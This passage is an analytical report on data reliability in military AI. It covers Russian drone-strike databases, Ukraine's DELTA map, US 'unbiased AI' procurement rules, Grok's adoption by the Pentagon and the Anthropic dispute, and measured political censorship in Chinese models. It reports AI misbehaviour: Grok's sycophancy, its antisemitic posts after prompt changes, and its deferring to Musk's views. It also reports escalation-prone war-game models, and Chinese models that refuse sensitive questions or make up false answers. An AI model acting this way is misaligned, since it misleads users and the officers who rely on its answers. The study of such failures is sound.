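In mid-2025, Belousov began a more systematic effort for drones by ordering a single database of the losses they inflict. Drones carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions, according to a senior officer of the unmanned forces cited by CSIS. The military now collects video, telemetry, strike results and scores for individual pilots. It links each pilot's footage to a personal identification number, lets instructors track whether the pilot is improving, and uses all of this material to train AI. Much of this detail comes from a ministry video of Belousov visiting a command post. CSIS considers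 the video most likely propaganda, so it is better evidence of the ministry's aims than of how well the system works.

A strike video is harder to fake than a one-sentence written report because it has to agree with the time, the drone's coordinates, the terrain on satellite images and anything a second drone recorded. The identification number also makes it harder for two pilots to claim the same hit. But the number only identifies the pilot. It doesn't prove that the footage is unaltered or that the target was what the pilot said, so CSIS overstates when it writes that the link between pilot and footage "eliminates opportunities to manipulate results".

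Later events make the claim look even weaker. ISW counted at least 35 videos between June and August 2026 that appeared to use AI to add Russian soldiers or flags to footage of Ukrainian settlements. Detection software flagged at least ten of them with high confidence. Checking the location did not expose the fakes because the background was often real footage of the right place. One Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of its battalion commanders after the unit published such a video.

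These were edited clips on social media. A forger has less opportunity when footage and telemetry go straight from a drone's controller to a database. CSIS reports that the ministry is testing this automatic transmission, though into a different database from the one that records losses.

Genuine footage can mislead if pilots have a reason to choose what they record. A pilot whose score depends on hits may prefer easy targets, attack a vehicle that someone else has already disabled, or fail to upload misses. If pilots make 100 attacks and hit 40 times, then upload all the hits but only half of the 60 misses, the database will show 40 hits in 70 attacks, a success rate of 57% instead of 40%. A model trained on this data will overestimate how often the drones hit. Automatic uploading would restore the missing failures, but it would not change which targets the pilots chose.

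Ukraine has strengthened the incentive by letting drone units earn points for video-confirmed strikes and exchange the points for equipment. Ukraine's points and Russia's scores could bias the data in the same way. This is an inference from incentives, not a measured effect, as is Lim's argument about Chinese readiness reports.

### DELTA and the difference between entering and holding

Ukraine's counterpart to Svod is DELTA, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources into a live map for Ukrainian forces and their foreign partners. DELTA is more mature than Svod. According to CSIS, Russian military scholars wrote in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in such software.

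Euromaidan Press's *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia exploits DELTA to create a false picture of its advances. He said DELTA shows where Russian forces have entered, but not whether they are only a sabotage or reconnaissance group, or what losses they have suffered. Partners who look at the map may conclude that Russia has occupied a place where fighting continues.

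The mechanism Zelensky describes requires no tampering with DELTA's information, although Euromaidan Press presents it as manipulation. Russia sends a few soldiers forward, and a correct record of their presence makes it appear to hold more ground than it does. Zelensky has an interest in persuading partners that Ukraine is losing less ground than they think, but his explanation is plausible because ISW describes the same trick outside DELTA. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have slipped into places they do not control and raised flags there so that people who map the war from open sources would count the ground as Russian.

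Russian commanders use the same ambiguity to mislead their superiors. In November 2026, a Russian blogger complained that the army was reporting limited assaults and reconnaissance missions as the capture of whole settlements, according to 24 Kanal's *Російські воєнкори обурені брехнею командування про фронт…* (2026). Separate labels for "entered", "contested" and "held", each with the time of the last sighting, would reduce the problem in both systems. A commander could still pick the wrong label, but a patrol would no longer be recorded as an occupation by default.

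Ukrainian officers also file false reports. Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's airborne forces, told journalists in November 2026 that false reporting depends largely on how superiors react to bad news, according to 24 Kanal's *Все зависит от реакции начальника* (2026). He said officers need to be able to report a lost position without fear of a disproportionate response. False reports by Ukrainian officers, as well as Russian patrols, can therefore make DELTA's map wrong.

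### Telling pressure from deception

Pressure from superiors and deception by an enemy can cause the same error on a map, but they tend to produce different patterns of error. Officers under pressure err in the direction their superiors want, probably most often near a deadline. An enemy may want to look stronger in one place and weaker in another, and has no reason to time its deception to the other army's deadlines. An army could test for pressure by comparing claims made just before a deadline with claims from quieter weeks, and checking both against imagery.

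In early 2025, a tampered version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used for maps, sent their locations and files to outsiders. CSIS reports only theft, but an intruder with enough access could also move the marks on a map. Svod runs on trusted devices, which should make such intrusions harder. But these devices can't stop an officer from filing a false report, because the sender and the device are both genuine.

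As with readiness reports, the best check on such an officer is independent evidence, perhaps from a drone crew under a different command. The officer's own requests can also help, since a battalion that keeps asking for reconnaissance flights over a village it claims to hold may not hold it. Apostol's remedy is to react more calmly to bad news, which addresses the motive for hiding it.

Neither step is enough against a decoy or a planted patrol, which can fool an honest and independent observer. For these, an army needs several kinds of sensor that the enemy would have to deceive separately, and a second look later. It also needs to know whether an officer lied or was deceived before it punishes anyone. If it dismisses officers who honestly reported what the enemy wanted them to see, others will have one more reason to hide their mistakes.

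## The US order for "objective" models and the choice of suppliers

Officers in China and Russia can mislead a model by filing false reports. In the United States, government orders require the models it buys to be truthful and free of ideological bias. Someone has to decide which answers are true and which are biased, and the companies that supply the models have their own rules. A supplier that disagrees can lose its contract.

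### What the three texts require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's one example of a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order binds agencies and affects companies through their contracts.

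The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned these principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies also had to give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

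At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test scores, user guides and a contact for complaints. It can also choose to ask about training, content filters, tests for bias and the system prompt. An agency that made only the required requests could miss a political instruction in the system prompt.

Agencies may also ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answer could reveal Chinese censorship or a change made for European regulators. The list of questions includes none about changes that American officials asked for.

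M-26-04 applies to the military departments, but not to national security systems. Under US law, these include systems that handle intelligence, are used to command forces, form part of a weapon or hold classified information, but not routine administrative software. Maven is almost certainly exempt, while a chatbot that helps staff fill in travel forms probably is not. Vought still encourages agencies to apply the rules to exempt systems as far as practicable.

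The third text, an AI strategy that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, has no such exemption and applies to the whole Department of War (2026). It bans models with ideological "tuning" that "interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". It also requires models to be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. He gave another official 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.

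Maven is therefore subject to Hegseth's broad ban on ideological tuning, but not necessarily to the OMB rules that let officials ask how a vendor tuned its model. Hegseth's text also omits the executive order's requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty. That requirement may be the most valuable part of the order for a commander, since the Air Force's experimental target recogniser was dangerous mainly because it gave wrong answers with high confidence.

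The same strategy makes careful testing harder. It requires vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and it describes rules on testing and certification as possible "blockers". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It could apparently waive the objectivity benchmark too, since that comes from Hegseth's memo.

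Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has influence over most of this. He runs the waiver board, which can remove obstacles to buying models quickly. The AI office, which must write the objectivity test, has also been part of his organisation since August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The office previously reported to the deputy secretary.

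In October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, issued templates for applying the principles and called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The templates let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of its purchase. But M-26-04 exempts classified systems, so requiring compliance with it doesn't by itself extend the OMB rules to them.

### The objectivity benchmark and the case for it

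Hegseth's benchmark was due on 9 April 2026, but no published version has surfaced. The AI office may have finished one and kept it internal. That would make it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the benchmark's answers. The October templates rely on documents from vendors, and Harper's account of them does not mention a benchmark.

The government has a reasonable case for wanting objective models. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon has already decided which answers to reward in tuning, without input from military users. If it trained the model to avoid discussing weapons, an officer could receive a vague answer about the blast radius of a bomb. If it trained the model to favour one side of a political dispute, an intelligence summary could lean the same way without anyone noticing. Developers can build political limits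 into a model, as DeepSeek's censored models show.

Hegseth's memo, however, gives no example of a military model that gave a false answer because of an American vendor's tuning. The executive order's examples are civilian, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The developer's choices caused that factual error, so it supports the claim that tuning can distort answers. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens in the text models that officers use to summarise reports or compare plans.

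The memo also treats complaints about usage policies and complaints about slanted answers as the same. A usage policy limits what a customer may do with a model. It might forbid surveillance, for instance, without changing any answer about a tank's range. A vendor can enforce the policy through the contract alone or train the model to refuse certain requests. A refusal can matter a great deal in a battle, but the officer at least knows that the answer is missing, whereas a slanted answer looks like any other.

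Refusals and errors can overlap. A model could respond to a forbidden question by withholding detail, and the officer might take the answer for the best one available. In a chain of programs like Maven's, software could also skip over a refusal and build a plan without the missing part. Testers can measure both faults by asking a model questions with known answers and counting refusals and errors separately. A model that refuses 10% of lawful military questions and answers the rest correctly needs a different remedy from one that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time.

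Removing usage limits would fix only the refusals. It could also increase false answers, if a model that used to refuse questions beyond its competence started guessing.

### Questions without an answer key

Mark Dalton, a technology policy director at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". Dalton accepts that a military needs accurate answers, but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Dalton also called the 90-day deadline unrealistic. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other civil liberties groups made a similar complaint about the rules for civilian agencies. They asked the government's procurement agency to drop the "unbiased AI" terms from its draft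 contracts, arguing that the terms are ill-defined.

Dalton's objection is weaker for some questions than for others. Testers can look up the correct answer to a question about a missile's range. An adversary's intentions are hidden, but testers can observe the consequences later. They could ask how likely a rival's fleet is to leave port within 30 days, rather than whether its government intends to blockade an island, and then compare the answer with what the fleet did.

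Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, which does not require an official to decide which answer is neutral. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the events happen 60% of the time, a model that always answers 90% gets a worse score, 0.33, because it is overconfident.

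One limit of this method is that wars and blockades are rare, so testers would have to rely mostly on smaller events. A correct warning can also prevent the event it predicts, which makes the model look wrong. And under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a vendor may have replaced the model before testers can check its 30-day forecasts.

Target priorities are harder, because an officer who ranks an air defence radar above a fuel depot is making a judgement about time, risk and purpose, and later events won't reveal a single correct order. The same is true of deciding how much risk of escalation to accept. Research cited by Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* found that models playing military decision-makers under time pressure tended towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes. In a war, this tendency could do far more harm than a model's views on diversity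 programmes, but a benchmark for "ideological tuning" could easily miss it because the phrase doesn't describe it well.

For questions of this kind, people chosen by the Pentagon would have to write the answer key. Their answers would serve as proxy labels, just as commanders' signatures do in a readiness report. A model could score well on the test by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

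Suppose a benchmark has 80 factual questions and 20 about an adversary's intentions, with an answer key that follows the department's current view. One model gets 76 of the facts right but agrees with the department on only eight of the other questions, for a total of 84. A rival gets 70 facts right and agrees with the department on 18, for a total of 88. The department would buy the rival, although it makes more than twice as many factual errors.

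Reporting the two scores separately would prevent this. Testers could also use prompt pairs, which M-26-04 mentions as a way to test for political bias. The two prompts ask the same question and differ in only one detail, such as a politician's party or a brigade's nationality. If the facts in the prompts are identical and the detail should not matter, a different assessment is evidence of a slant. But a Russian brigade and a Ukrainian one may fight differently, in which case a model that treated them identically would be less accurate.

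The critics are therefore right that the term is undefined where it matters most, but this doesn't make every test of objectivity meaningless. They also haven't shown that an official's view has become the standard. Without a public benchmark, that remains a prediction based on vendors' incentives, though those incentives are strong. M-26-04 tells agencies to make key requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. McCarter's *Flag On The Field*, a legal commentary for contractors, warns that violations could also lead to claims that the vendor defrauded the government. A vendor that doesn't know what "objective" means therefore has good reason to find out what its customer believes and tune the model to match.

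### How Grok reached the Pentagon's networks

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful test of how the government applies its own standards. Most of what is known about the internal warnings about Grok comes from unnamed sources in one article, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Later letters and articles repeat its findings without independently confirming them.

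The AI office declined to pursue Grok under President Biden. According to the Journal's sources, officials had difficulty tracing the data xAI used to train the model and considered its safeguards weak. They also thought that xAI had done too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find weaknesses. In November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) completed a classified review of several language models. It concluded that Grok had security concerns that others, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. This finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

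xAI's Grok model posted antisemitic comments in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon still gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million that July, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, was deciding whether to offer Grok to other agencies. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency approved families of models after they passed evaluations, and that Grok 3 and 4 would go to a safety board once staff had evaluated them.

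The process then came under political pressure. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing service, wrote in an email that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. "WH" presumably stands for the White House, and the schedule is the list from which agencies buy. The email is good evidence that officials wanted Grok available quickly, but it doesn't show that they asked anyone to change a test result or one of Grok's answers. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced a government-wide agreement with a route to versions of Grok that meet the Pentagon's security grades.

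The advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) argued that the purchase violated the administration's own AI principles. It cited testimony in which, by its account, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted an executive order. If that account is right, the government did not apply its neutrality standard consistently. Officials may also have expected the government version to behave differently from the public one.

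GSA staff remained worried. Their report described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what users asked when it ran without added safeguards. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting, the agency considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Gruenbaum replied that GSA had followed its established procedures and was keeping Grok on the schedule. But GSA's own testing site for federal employees displayed xAI's logo without offering Grok.

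Sycophancy matters more in a planning tool than it might in a search engine. An officer who asks whether an attack will work may already have told the model which answer they hope for. A sycophantic model would then repeat that optimism, and the officer could mistake it for a second opinion.

People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting also told the Journal that recent tests found it more susceptible than other models to data poisoning. The Journal did not describe the tests. Showing that a model is easier to poison in training would normally require training it on altered data, which outside reviewers can rarely do with a commercial model. The testers may instead have given Grok false documents and checked whether it relied on them. If it did, the weakness would be in how it handles operational data, and a user could reduce it by verifying the documents.

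Despite the warnings, the Pentagon agreed in December 2025 to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its new chatbot platform for staff, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Hegseth announced the plan in January at SpaceX, another Musk company. Six Democrats asked him in a letter of 9 February whether the department had compared Grok with other models, and whether xAI or SpaceX could see what military users typed into it (U.S. Senate, 2026).

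Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left later that week or soon after. Johnson's team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. According to the Journal's sources, Johnson resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought, but in a public farewell Johnson spoke only of a team "faced with impossible situations". Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten posts as of that month.

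By 23 February, the Pentagon had agreed to allow Grok on classified systems. Officials hoped this deal, and a similar one they wanted with Google, would put pressure on Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" condition that Anthropic had refused. This suggests willingness to drop limits on use helped Grok compete, regardless of its accuracy. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, did not think Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" across the tasks that matter to the department.

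Some officials did see a use for Grok in war games, because they found it good at imitating an adversary. The readiness to comply that worried GSA might explain this, since a model that refuses violent tasks would make a poor enemy commander. But a sycophantic model could also play the enemy that the planners expect. Testers could check for this by giving it records of past battles, without the names or outcomes, and comparing its moves with those of the real commanders.

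xAI's public defence is thin. The company and Musk did not respond to the Journal, and xAI gave FedScoop no comment. The news aggregator Particle, in Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called xAI after GSA's head raised concerns. xAI reportedly answered that it had a separate platform for government and that safety fixes were under way. This is second-hand, but the point about a separate platform is fair. A fault in the public chatbot may come from a system prompt or a web feed that the government version doesn't have. The NSA's review is also old. It predates Grok 3 and 4, so it cannot settle how the 2026 versions behave.

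In a letter dated 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions and asked for answers by 30 March. They included whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys, which safeguards protected the model from data poisoning, and what would prevent it from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. A test report would have been the most useful answer, because it would show whether the department had found the reported faults and whether xAI had fixed them.

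Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, Grok under the name Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Google's Gemini had been there since the platform opened in December 2025. The Department of War announced that Grok was accredited for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5 and could help with market research and supply chains. The impact level does not indicate whether the model's answers are true, and the department did not mention any test of objectivity in the announcement.

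By then, GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff could not submit any work they had not put through AI at least once. With so many users, even a small slant in a model could affect many documents.

The military presents the choice of three models as a safeguard. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes it as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". If three models were each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, the majority answer would be wrong on about 10%. But models trained on much of the same text will share some errors. If their vendors also tuned them to satisfy the same official view, their agreement on a political question would be weak evidence that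 the answer was right.

### Anthropic and the power to alter a model

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. These limits on use would not have changed Claude's answers to analysts' questions, such as how many tanks appear in a satellite image. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems.

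They could have affected whether Claude answered at all. The Pentagon was legitimately worried about depending on a company that might refuse a request or withdraw its model during an operation. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any supplier can fall behind. A second supplier addresses that risk even if nobody has proved that the first one's answers were distorted.

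Changing suppliers also changes the answers a system gives. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that about 90% of the wider transition was complete. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". These are reports of users' preferences, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' error rates on Maven's tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the switch made Maven's answers better or worse.

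The government made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have split over it. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

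The majority's concern has a sound technical basis, since a vendor can change a model's answers through its tuning or system prompt. But that ability is not evidence that Anthropic slanted an answer, and Google, OpenAI and xAI have it too. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that seventeen former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

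The size of the risk depends on who installs the updates. A vendor that can change a running model from outside can alter its later answers, but if the Pentagon keeps a fixed copy on its own network, the vendor can influence only the versions it delivers. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes those deliveries frequent, which increases the Pentagon's exposure to the influence that its lawyers called dangerous.

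A fixed copy would also make changes easier to detect. Before each update, staff could put the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions, several times each to allow for random variation, and read the answers that consistently differ. Some differences would be improvements, but others might show that the new model's answers had become more favorable to one weapon or more hostile to one country. This test would catch a slant whether it came from the vendor's own views or an official's request, provided the staff were free to report it.

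An "any lawful use" clause stops a vendor from restricting the customer, but it doesn't specify who may request such a change or stop the customer from asking for a slant. In May 2026, eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, agreed to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use". GSA, by contrast, removed a provision on "all lawful purposes" from its draft terms for civilian agencies after public comments.

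A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require Pentagon suppliers with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their models' parameters and training. They would also have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and significant faults in a model within seven days. The bill is mainly about theft, sabotage and models that evade their safeguards. A company that retuned its model at an official's request might not report it, because no intruder would be involved and the company might not consider the result a fault.

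## What political steering did to Grok and DeepSeek

Most of the evidence on how steering affects models comes from commercial chatbots, because outsiders can question them and sometimes download them. xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon has since put on its own networks, failed publicly twice in 2025 after someone changed its instructions. DeepSeek built political limits into its models under Chinese law, and several research groups have measured the effects.

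### Changing the prompt and changing the model

A language model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution P(*y* | *s*, *x*; θ), where *x* is the user's question, *s* is the system prompt and θ stands for the model's parameters. An operator who edits the system prompt changes *s*, and the effect ends when the operator removes the edit. Tuning changes θ, so its effects appear in every copy of the model, including copies that other people download and run with their own prompts.

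In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots. The paper then showed that a modest amount of politically slanted training data could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

A company can also use a separate filter to block or replace an answer after the model has written it. To the user, this may look the same as a refusal by the model. Someone who runs the model on their own computers avoids the filter, but the changes that tuning made to the model's parameters remain.

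### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, xAI's social network. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked for a player's statistics, and that the behaviour lasted a few hours.

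xAI did not publish the instruction, so its wording can't explain how a political message ended up in a reply about baseball. The likely reason is that a system prompt accompanies every question, and an instruction without clear limits applies to all of them.

xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its code review. It promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

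Grok's failure in July was longer and more serious. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated other code that Grok relied on, which brought back obsolete instructions, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

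The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM on 8 July. xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, although users could still question the chatbot privately. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and restored the account that Saturday with an apology, as CNN's Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

xAI traced the posts to three instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied from its statement. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. But when a thread already contained hate speech, an instruction to match its tone was enough to make Grok add more. Instructions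 about style had changed the content of the answers.

xAI found these lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking how the answers change. This is better evidence of cause than the timing alone, but xAI published no figures from the tests and had an interest in blaming old code rather than its model. Musk blamed the model as well, writing on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations can be true, because the same three lines might have done little harm to a model that had learned less from extremist text.

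Willison found that the sentence about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so publishing them did not expose the July fault. He urged the company to update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. A customer such as the Pentagon could similarly keep a log of the full text that reaches the model, with an alert when any line changes. That would have caught both incidents within minutes, provided the person reading the alert was free to object.

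Grok 4, which xAI released that same month, had a subtler fault that arose without a slanted instruction. When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and matched its answer to that, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The company also admitted that when users asked for Grok's surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from publicity about the earlier failure.

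The pressure on Grok came from inside a private company, and neither of xAI's accounts involves a government. It is less clear who applied it. Musk has a history of claiming that South Africa has seen a "white genocide", which a South African court and experts reject, but xAI's statement on the May incident doesn't connect him to the change. Gold writes that the company blamed a "rogue employee", but VentureBeat attributes the phrase to Grok, whose explanation of who edited its prompt is not evidence.

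### China's rules for public chatbots

DeepSeek's political limits have a legal background. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Before release, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator audits the models and can punish companies that break the rules.

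*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the technical standards for testing models against these rules. A company must submit 2,000 questions covering the official risk categories, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

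A model can pass this test by refusing sensitive questions and may fail if it answers them frankly. The limit on wrongful refusals should discourage overcaution, but CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, they can choose easy ones about cooking or geography, and their models can still refuse anything close to a sensitive subject. A company that wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to make its model more cautious than the law requires.

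### How much DeepSeek's models censor

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. Sometimes the models disputed the question or left out the main fact, and sometimes they made up an answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. For a reader who doesn't know who Liu was, that answer is worse than a refusal.

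The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't fully explain the larger gap on more sensitive ones. An early version of ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. That fits the theory that regulation causes the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins. Pan and Xu state that their study does not prove causation.

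*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger design, similar to the prompt pairs in the White House rules on "unbiased" AI. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models, including one from DeepSeek, were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused help with organising people more often than help with expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering would have supported the government.

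Liu and colleagues' comparison between countries was much less conclusive. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when they shuffled the models' nationality labels, a difference at least that large appeared in about 24% of the arrangements, and the original difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case, but it is a poor basis for ranking them against American ones.

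The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as its American reference models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). That ratio doesn't show how often either group did so. The press release quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so the agency was under some pressure too.

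CAISI's next results were more precise and didn't simply favour the American side. It scored each model by the average share of Party talking points its answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only ability and cost.

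A model that refuses many political requests may be censoring, or it may just be cautious about propaganda. To distinguish the two, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless claims and with requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points on the claims about China, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with those claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). Political censorship, rather than safety training, accounted for part of the low scores of two Chinese labs.

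Testing in English alone can miss much of the censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or slanted their answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese.

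The way a user reaches the model also matters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 and found that its answers differed markedly from those of other, mostly Western models. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show the difference. However, the security company CrowdStrike still met political refusals when it ran the downloaded model without any filter, so DeepSeek's own filters do not account for all the censorship. The choice of questions or the settings at Amazon may explain why the two results differ. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes political limits trained into R1 and further filters around it in DeepSeek's app.

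### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code
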